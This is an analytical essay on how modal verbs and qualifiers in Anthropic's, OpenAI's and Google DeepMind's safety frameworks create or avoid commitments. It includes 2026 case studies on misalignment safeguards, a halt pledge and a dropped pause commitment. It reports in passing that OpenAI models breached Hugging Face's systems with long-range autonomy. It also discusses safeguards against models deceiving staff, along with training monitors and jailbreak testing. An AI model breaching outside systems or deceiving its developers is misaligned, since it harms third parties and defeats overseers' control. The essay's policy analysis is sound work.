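The strongest sentence about stopping work depends on a condition that Anthropic may be unable to check. An appendix covers the case in which Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In that case, Anthropic writes, "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Anthropic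 warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether such a scenario applies.

Outside these scenarios, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", which commits it to nothing definite. Version 3.1 also made it clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This permission adds nothing to what Anthropic could already do, but without it a reader could have inferred from the list of scenarios that Anthropic meant to pause only in those.

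### Roadmap goals under the heading "We will"

Anthropic describes the contents of the middle column of its table as both plans and commitments. The column's heading is "our plan as a company", but in a footnote to that heading, Anthropic writes that the column "summarizes commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts". In the next sentence of the footnote, it calls the contents "plans" again.

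The difference matters most in the row on automated research. That row applies once AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Its middle column lists five things under "We will". Four of them correspond to goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of targets that the policy requires Anthropic to maintain. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic writes that the roadmap's goals "are not hard commitments but rather public goals". The table compares the five items with the roadmap that Anthropic (2026) updated on 19 October.

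| Under "We will" in the policy | Status in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | Anthropic believes it broadly achieved its goals for the first two projects |
| Achieve an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development | Open, with a target date of 1 January 2027 |
| Perform systematic alignment assessments, which examine how the model tends to behave | Goal retired "in its current form" |
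| Make internal testing better at finding ways around safeguards than outside participants are | Completed and removed |
| Publish Risk Reports on all of this, with external review | Not a roadmap goal |

Anthropic's policy and roadmap use different verbs for similar commitments. In the policy, Anthropic "will comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs" of its critical development work. In the roadmap, it writes, "We aim to establish comprehensive, centralized records" of the same work, under a heading that begins "Moving toward". The policy's list has no exceptions, but in the roadmap Anthropic writes that by the time AI can automate research, "we expect to have accomplished most of the goals". For ASL-3 protections, the wording is "will maintain or improve on" in the policy and "plan to maintain or improve" in the roadmap. Anthropic probably meant the same thing by both, because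 it soon adds in the roadmap that the protections "will be at least as rigorous" as today's.

A reader who trusted the verb would therefore mistake four public goals for promises. According to the footnote, however, readers should not treat the column as containing anything additional. On that reading, each item has only the force it has in its original document, and the roadmap items remain goals. The statement that they aren't hard commitments works like the disclaimer in an employee manual. But that statement is several pages away from the list, so someone who reads only the table won't see it.

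In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count the row on automated research among Anthropic's unilateral commitments, but describe it as a commitment "to pursue the relevant goals". A duty to pursue a goal is a sensible compromise between a promise and a hope, but the policy's wording doesn't quite support that reading, because "complete" and "achieve" describe results.

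Even careful readers can omit a qualifier when they summarize a commitment. Williams and Freund write in their summary that Anthropic commits to matching competitors' safeguards if these are more effective and cost about the same. Later in the article, they more precisely describe a commitment to make "a significant effort" to match them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework uses the weaker wording and adds that Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" development in this situation.

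The roadmap itself also uses "will" for goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former goals, includes one on internal testing whose second paragraph began "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The next paragraph began "We have moderate confidence that we can achieve this goal." That statement would be unwelcome in a promise, but it is useful information about a research target.

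Anthropic reached this target almost three months early, even though its commitment was weak. In 24 comparisons on biological-weapons safeguards, its automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once.

For the alignment goal, Anthropic ran an extra check on a sample of its training data. The check caught nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, then retired the goal while it considers which goals would be more effective. It still runs an automated alignment assessment, so the policy's "We will" isn't false, but the column now summarises a goal that no longer exists in that form.

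Anthropic has labelled such sentences more clearly elsewhere. In October 2024 it published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards before the safeguards were ready, and called them "non-binding descriptions of our future ASL-3 safeguard plans". The plans often use "will", as in "Our deployment safeguards will employ a defense-in-depth strategy". The security section uses bare commands such as "Implement" and "Require", which look even stricter. Because the label comes just before the plans, a reader is unlikely to take either form as a promise.

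### OpenAI's present tense

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mostly describes what the company does. All 18 sentences in the section on security are in the present tense, such as "Model execution is sandboxed" (models run in isolated environments). Only one of them uses "may", in stating that the provision of access "may be monitored and logged". In the section on safety mitigations, five of the six sentences have their main verb in the plain present, and the other uses "may".

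OpenAI explains this style in its introduction, where it says it wrote the document to explain how it meets its regulatory obligations and "to document our current technical and organizational processes", and that it will update the framework as those processes change. The text therefore resembles the detective's list in Anscombe's story, which has to match whatever the shopper puts in the cart. If OpenAI stopped isolating its models, the natural correction would be to delete the sentence saying that it does.

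But OpenAI also treats the document as a standard for its own conduct, not just a description of it. It mentions legal and compliance reviews "to ensure that risk management functions adhere to this Framework". Where the European code applies, OpenAI promises to write and carry out a plan to remedy any "non-adherence". California's law supports this reading, since it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

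One sentence is hard to read as a description: if the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless" further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". It covers every future case, including cases that have never arisen, so it works as a rule. In a contract, Adams would probably rewrite it as a prohibition with "shall not", and he would want to know who is forbidden to act, which the passive leaves unstated. The sentence also doesn't identify who decides that a risk is acceptable or that a measure has reduced it sufficiently.

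A present-tense statement is more informative when it is specific. An inspector with access could check whether "Model weights are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)" is true. "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations" could hardly be false, because OpenAI decides what is appropriate. The Second Circuit drew a similar line between Jinkosolar's specific statements about its pollution equipment and Cigna's general statements about integrity.

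"Will" appears mostly in the passages on updating documents. OpenAI "will complete a Framework Assessment at least once every 12 months" and commits to publishing a log of material changes within 30 days. As in Anthropic's policy, the most definite promises are about documentation. This is understandable, because a company can be surer of finishing a report on time than of how dangerous its next model will be. Still, outsiders learn more about when OpenAI will revise the framework than about what it would consider too dangerous to release.

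The only use of "commits to" is also about the document itself. OpenAI "commits to ensuring that this FGF [its framework] is state-of-the-art" and up to date. On the opening page, OpenAI writes "we are committed to" about the safe development of AI and transparency. "Commits to" makes a promise by stating it, whereas "are committed to" can describe an attitude, much like the declarations in Cigna's code of ethics.

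OpenAI describes its practices more definitely in its August announcement, which covers a system that monitors models during training and testing. When the system raises its highest-priority alert, it pages three teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". This wording specifies who acts, what they do, when, and what triggers the duty.

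OpenAI uses "expect" to tell its staff what to do, whereas Anthropic's "We expect to" forecasts its own success. A word list that classed "expect" as a prediction would therefore misclassify the clearest instruction in OpenAI's announcement. In the same passage, OpenAI uses "aim" for something less certain, that the system will issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

### What "may" and "as appropriate" leave to OpenAI

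All three sentences in the section on outside experts in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework use "may". OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", this "may include independent third-party evaluators", and the company "may also rely on" research reports and discussions. Readers can learn from the section that outside review is possible, but not whether any particular model will be reviewed, who would review it or whether OpenAI would follow the advice.

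Readers could easily infer a stronger commitment from it, since people in the survey of clinical guidelines saw some obligation even in "may". A section headed "Input from external experts" also suggests that such input is normal. Other passages support that impression without adding a duty. For example, when OpenAI analyses whether a model has reached a danger threshold, it considers additional evidence "such as" expert consultations and third-party evaluations.

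OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", both during development and after release. This "may" could describe assessments as happening at various stages, or it could mean that OpenAI is free to assess a model at any stage but doesn't have to. If OpenAI always assesses models throughout their lifecycle, "takes place" would have been clearer.

"As appropriate" has more than one use. OpenAI investigates, escalates and remedies possible safety incidents "as appropriate", which lets it adjust its response to the size of the problem. This is sensible, because a false alarm doesn't need a remedy.

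The phrase "as appropriate" is more troubling in the passage on model reports, the documents in which OpenAI explains to European regulators why a model's risks are acceptable. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, has seriously undermined that explanation, it says "we will update our Model Report as appropriate" after a new risk assessment. This condition is already demanding, so a reader would expect an update whenever it is met. "As appropriate" probably refers to the update's content, but a lawyer defending OpenAI could argue that it lets the company decide whether to make one.

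The next paragraph sets a low minimum. Every six months, OpenAI "will in any event determine whether to update" the report for its most capable models. This obliges the company to decide whether to update the report, but not to update it. It resembles the duty to consider hiring someone "in good faith", which Adams thought would be unenforceable. OpenAI narrows its discretion a little by listing three cases in which it won't consider an update necessary, such as when it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

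Qualifiers can also weaken a sentence that has no modal verb. OpenAI writes that it documents its reasons for accepting a model's risks, "as informed by" its internal Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate". The duty to write down reasons is clear. But if the company consulted no experts, it could say that none were available or that consulting them wasn't appropriate, and the sentence would still be true.

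### "Aims to address" or "ensure" at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind describes its safety framework with a weaker verb in the document than on its website. The document describes the framework as "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks" from highly capable models. *Frontier Safety*, on the company's website, describes it as protocols that "ensure our most advanced AI models remain reliable", well tested and in line with human values.

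A reader of the website could reasonably take "ensure" to mean that the outcome is certain. "Aims to address" is more accurate, since no developer can guarantee that its models will always be reliable. It is also the wording in the document that staff and regulators are more likely to consult. The website's "ensure" is probably promotional, and an American court might well call it puffery.

Other statements leave out either the subject or the duty. The website lists steps such as "Where required or appropriate, involve external parties to help inform and guide the approach." The bare verb looks like an instruction, but "where required or appropriate" lets the company decide when to follow it unless another rule requires it. In a post on the latest versions, Google DeepMind (2025) says it "continue[s] to apply safety and security mitigations" before a model reaches certain danger thresholds.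 "Continue to" describes an existing practice, so the statement could be false today, but it isn't a promise that the practice will last.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers it an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" also depends on internal judgement. Replacing the verb wouldn't help if the company alone decides whether it has met the condition.

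### Ten sentences read in two ways

To show where a verb misleads, ten sentences or parts of sentences were labeled twice in a short exercise. The first label was based on the verb alone, and the second also took into account who acts, what they do, when, and with which qualifiers. For the first label, "will" and "shall" counted as a commitment, "expect" and "aim" as a goal or forecast, "should" as advice, "may" as a choice, and the plain present as a description. Wherever "will" came before another verb, the first label was "commitment".

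The first six examples in the table come from Anthropic, the next three from OpenAI and the last from Google DeepMind.

| Wording | By the verb | On a full reading |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." | Commitment | Commitment, with a definite act and interval |
| "We will: [...] Achieve an 'eyes on everything' state" | Commitment | Goal, because it comes from the roadmap |
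| "We will aim to minimize redactions" | Commitment | Goal, with no limit on redactions |
| "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column" | Goal or forecast | Goal or forecast |
| "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" | Advice | Advice, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone |
| "A report shall be deemed significantly redacted if" | Commitment | Definition |
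| "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | Description | Commitment, though OpenAI judges whether the measures suffice |
| "OpenAI will complete a Framework Assessment at least once every 12 months" | Commitment | Commitment, with a definite act and deadline |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Choice | Choice |
| "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks" | Goal or forecast | Goal or forecast |

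The two readings disagree on four of the ten examples. The errors come from "will", "shall" and the present tense, the forms a reader would rely on to find commitments. The weaker verbs "expect", "should", "may" and "aims" cause none. Five examples look like commitments by their verbs, but only two are. A reader who went by the verbs would also miss the sentence about deployment, which is probably the one that matters most to the public.

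"Shall" appears only once in Anthropic's policy, in a sentence under which a report is deemed significantly redacted if the chief executive, the board or certain others judge that it fits the description. This "shall" imposes no duty and fails the has-a-duty test, because a report can't have a duty to be deemed anything. Kimble would call it a false imperative and use "is".

Better rules would reduce the errors. Zhu's scale treats present-tense statements of practice as standing commitments, which would correct the label for the deployment sentence, but it would also label "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations" a strong commitment. A rule that also covered the verb after "will" would classify "will aim" correctly. No rule about verbs could correct the label for "Achieve", because the evidence that it is a goal is in the policy's introduction and in another document.

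Some of the full readings are disputable. Williams and Freund would presumably call the "eyes on everything" item a commitment to pursue a goal, and someone who stresses that OpenAI's framework describes current processes could call the deployment sentence a description. The ten examples illustrate different kinds of agreement and disagreement, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how often verbs mislead readers of safety frameworks.

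### Grading a whole framework

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) tries to grade how strongly an entire framework directs a developer's behaviour, according to whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands particular actions. These grades come from affordance theory, which studies what objects enable or require their users to do. For example, a web form demands a phone number if it can't be submitted without one, but only requests it if the field is marked as optional.

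Coggins and colleagues start from the premise that a document can't demand anything. This is true in the sense that applies to the web form, because a sentence can't physically stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

But on that premise, no law can require anything either. Colorado's "shall arrest" did not make the police arrest anyone, and a driver can ignore a speed limit. If no text reaches the top grade, we can't use that grade to show that OpenAI's framework is weaker than a statute or a well-drafted contract. The premise treats what a sentence requires and whether anyone will enforce it as the same question.

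The Preparedness Framework contains demands, in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI writes that "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised their risks. For models that reach the higher, Critical threshold, "we also require safeguards" during development. An employee who released a High-capability model without safeguards could not claim that the framework only requested them. OpenAI could also discipline the employee, so the demand has some internal enforcement.

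The demand on the people in charge is much weaker. A Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", with oversight from a committee of the board. The people who have to follow the rule can therefore also decide that a risk is sufficiently minimised. This allocation of decisions supports Coggins and colleagues' doubts about what the framework guarantees, without relying on the premise that texts can't make demands.

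In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria for managing risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They criticised both the substance of the frameworks and their vagueness, including the phrases "may consider" and "as appropriate". OpenAI's newer framework uses "as appropriate" repeatedly, and Anthropic's "would strongly consider pausing" closely resembles "may consider".

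A framework can lose points because it is vague about a measure or leaves it out, and a clearly worded framework that covers few risks would still score badly. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a third of a framework's sentences are binding. The scores are also older than the texts discussed here. When METR compiled its list that month, Anthropic was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind at 3.0, and OpenAI hadn't yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic has since dropped its earlier commitment to pause, which made its policy looser about stopping development, and added Risk Reports, which made it more definite about disclosure. Together, these changes could leave a single percentage score the same.

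## Did the verb decide the matter when a framework was disputed or changed?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to comply with the safety frameworks they write. This gives critics a legal reason to argue about a framework's wording, and they began doing so within weeks. In the disputes of 2026, people disagreed about when a duty began, how far it reached and whether the company should have dropped it, but hardly anyone disagreed about what a verb meant.

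### How California turns a description into a duty

Under the central sentence of Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer is a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

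Senate Bill 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights. If OpenAI's framework states that encryption protects its model weights, OpenAI has to keep encrypting them for as long as that sentence is there, whereas a company can normally change what it does first and correct its description afterwards. The sentence is binding without the word "shall" because the statute's own "shall" requires the developer to do what its framework describes.

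But the statute can't make a vague sentence precise. If a framework states that the developer "may" consult outside experts, the developer complies whether or not it consults any. A developer can apparently cover the use of outside assessors, one of the ten subjects, with such a sentence, because it only has to describe its approach. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer that commits to less therefore has less to comply with, which is the incentive that worried the Supreme Court in Sandin.

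A developer can also change its framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The rule doesn't require advance notice, so a developer could change a safeguard, act on the new version the next day, and publish it with a justification weeks later. It is unclear whether a court would accept the unpublished version as the framework in the meantime, since the developer also has a duty to publish.

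A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The total could be larger because the statute doesn't define what counts as a single violation.

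The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This exemption covers only statements. If a developer honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework, skips a test and announces that it has complied, the exemption could excuse the announcement but not the skipped test. In practice, the Attorney General may still prefer not to sue over an ambiguous sentence.

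### Europe's code and the separate compliance documents

The European Union's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to do this, and Williams and Freund say its safety chapter makes the relevant parts of the Act concrete. The chapter introduces broad commitments with "Signatories commit to" and more detailed measures with "Signatories will". One of these measures requires signatories to carry out the processes in their own frameworks, so the Code, like the Californian statute, can make a company's description of its processes binding.

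Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. A company that signs can rely on the Code to show that it meets the Act's requirements, while one that doesn't must show this another way.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document for regulators alongside their older voluntary policies. Shortly before the Californian statute took effect, Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and other legal requirements. Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI's counterpart is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

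Separating the documents probably limits the duty to comply, since a company can argue that it has to obey only the one it wrote for regulators. That argument might not succeed, because the statute defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy can fit that definition. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document.

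The three cases below can't establish how often a framework's verbs predict what a company does. They are also unusual in that each became widely known because people objected to it.

### The trigger for safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required, and so had broken Californian law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quoted OpenAI as saying it was "confident in our compliance".

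The dispute concerned one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI had written "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards protect against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff. The neighbouring column describes the risks, one of which arises "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction.

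Nobody in the dispute seems to have doubted that "Require" creates a requirement. OpenAI could have pointed out that the column's heading calls its contents "guidelines", but it argued instead that the condition in the risk column also applied to the safeguard. On that reading, a model needed the safeguard only if it had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its "intended meaning" more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

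OpenAI's reading is possible. The heading also calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and only the risk that mentions autonomy in that row clearly involves a misaligned model. A model that can't work alone for long is presumably less able to sabotage its developer.

The critics' reading fits the text better. The safeguard already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and a drafter who wanted a second could have added it there. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written before the dispute, calls cybersecurity "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment", which is closer to the critics' reading. In Kingdomware, the veterans' procurement case, the Supreme Court held that a phrase about the purpose of a duty did not limit the duty. A court could likewise treat OpenAI's description of the risk as a reason for the safeguard, not a condition on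 it.

The answer mattered because, if the standard applied, OpenAI probably hadn't met it. The company was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the use had taken place. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal deployment.

Even if autonomy was a condition, OpenAI had to judge from weak evidence whether the model had it. The company wrote that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no such autonomy on these tests and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

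OpenAI was uncertain about both the model's cybersecurity capability and its autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but it went ahead without the safeguards because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to require them. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards on its own reading of the framework.

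The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. This criticism is fair because OpenAI explained what it meant by the rule in the same document that announced the affected model, and a reader can't easily tell such a clarification from an amendment. The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group the final decision on whether a model is covered, but gives no one the final decision on what the safeguards column means. If the Attorney General sued, a court would have to decide. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

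The wording mattered less for OpenAI's later models. After OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's systems in July, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy. If he was right, OpenAI needed the safeguards under either reading, and the only remaining question was whether it had them.

### OpenAI's pledge to halt at the "Critical" level

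For models that reach the higher danger level in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote an even firmer instruction in the same table: "halt further development". The halt lasts "Until we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would be good enough for that level. No "may", "aim" or "as appropriate" qualifies the instruction.

In July, several safety specialists argued that the models involved in the Hugging Face breach might have reached this level (reported in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Calvin thought at least one of them appeared to meet the definition and asked whether OpenAI would develop the required safeguards before going further. Johnston thought "a plain reading" put the models at the Critical level but saw room for dispute.

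One way to reach the level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston thought it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough to count. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. The critics and OpenAI hadn't settled whether the models met the condition for "halt", so they never got to the question of what the word required.

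That question came up again two weeks later over Astra, a model that was still in development and had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The table shows what happened to development over the next few weeks.

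| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models intended for release; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release; still held back some smaller experimental runs |

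OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that some of Astra's training and testing already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, but the framework's table, taken literally, requires a halt.

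OpenAI could defend the partial pause in several ways. It didn't formally designate Astra as Critical until September, and by then it had set out the safeguards it thought such a model needed. The instruction also lasts only until the company has "specified" its standards, so on a literal reading it could end the halt by writing them down. Other passages imply that work can continue. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, systems at the Critical level require safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk "during development", which would be pointless if all development had stopped.

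These defences weaken the pledge considerably. If the halt begins only when the company finishes assessing a model, most of the dangerous work could happen before then. OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it announced Astra's designation. In August, it also treated the possibility that Astra might be Critical as enough reason to apply its strictest controls, but the framework doesn't state whether such a possibility is enough to justify a halt.

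A more reasonable reading is that OpenAI had to stop until it had both chosen adequate safeguards and put them in place for the work it wanted to resume. OpenAI came close to doing that in August, when it reviewed each kind of work separately before restarting it. But outsiders can't check whether the safeguards were adequate, and the framework leaves that decision to OpenAI's leadership.

OpenAI reported that the pause delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the pledge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which gave the company a strong reason to improve security whatever the framework required. The framework had a clearer effect on disclosure, because OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical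 the day after reaching that conclusion.

OpenAI had not planned to apply the old text to such a model. In the 2025 framework, it wrote, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". In August the company was still rewriting the framework, so the forecast was wrong. This was not a breach, because "expect" does not create an obligation, but an earlier update might have made clear how much work OpenAI had to stop.

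The legal status of the pledge was also uncertain. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under Californian law, but in July called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. Between the two articles, OpenAI had published its separate framework for regulators, which may explain the change.

Later in August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the original bill, asked California to make the law stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI wanted the state to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity while companies develop models. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, suggested the added cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he also thought the measures might be necessary.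 Under the proposal, OpenAI's competitors would have to monitor their models too, and OpenAI could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own policy.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and its escape clause

Anthropic's case was about a change to a policy, not an alleged breach. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment that many readers considered the most important. Williams and Freund quote the earlier description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe, unless Anthropic had measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

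A footnote made the commitment conditional. Under the original policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the risk.

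Someone who read only the main text would therefore have misjudged the commitment, even if they interpreted its verbs carefully. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. The New Jersey court in Woolley wanted employers to put disclaimers in a very prominent place, and a footnote is not very prominent.

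Version 3.0 changed more than the pause. The table is based on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that remain too high | Implied pause, with an exception for competitors' conduct | No commitment to pause; public Risk Reports explain decisions to proceed |
| Future safeguards | Start high and could fall if competitors do less | Start lower and rise if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
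| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such commitment at this level |
| Protection of model weights against attackers backed by states | Anthropic's own commitment | Recommendation for the whole industry |

The change in the second row is easy to overlook because both versions let competitors' behaviour affect Anthropic's safeguards, and in some situations they could lead to the same conduct. But Anthropic had to justify doing less than it had promised under the earlier version, whereas under version 3.0 someone who wants stronger safeguards has to show that the conditions for them exist.

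In its announcement, Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Government action had been slow. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and the research organisation RAND had described the highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

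Karnofsky defends flexible wording more generally. He argues that a rigid commitment helps if its writers correctly foresee what the company ought to do, but otherwise it can divert staff from more useful safety work or encourage them to satisfy only the letter of the rule. It can also distort risk assessments, because staff are under pressure to conclude that a model isn't dangerous if the opposite finding would force the company to pause. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, with embarrassment as the main penalty for missing them.

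The history of the policy gives this argument some support, but not as much as Karnofsky suggests. Anthropic credits the earlier version with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Karnofsky thinks this happened mainly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders supported the goal. But the old policy also presented the safeguards as a condition for releasing more capable models, so this history doesn't show that a public goal alone would have worked as well. Karnofsky concedes that the flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing.

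Williams and Freund were critical at first, and they still think removing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in defiance of the old policy would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They doubt that a Risk Report that admits the risk is too high but defends the release would provoke the same reaction. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

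They viewed the new policy more favourably after studying it. They had never thought a pause likely, and think it is better to admit real constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. If Anthropic had kept the old text and used its exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, and note that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards.

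Readers no longer have to find a footnote to learn that the pause was conditional, which is an improvement. But it doesn't make up for the loss of the stronger commitment, because critics now have no general pause commitment to hold Anthropic to. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes unconditionally.

Californian law may not have required Anthropic to justify the change, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from the company's compliance framework. Anthropic published its reasons the same day anyway. Two months earlier, it had praised the law for ensuring that transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". The law does less to stop a company from abandoning a practice openly, because the company can change its framework and publish a justification.

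Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have offered more firm commitments in exchange for the one it removed. They suggest minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability. Anthropic could promise either without knowing what its competitors will do.
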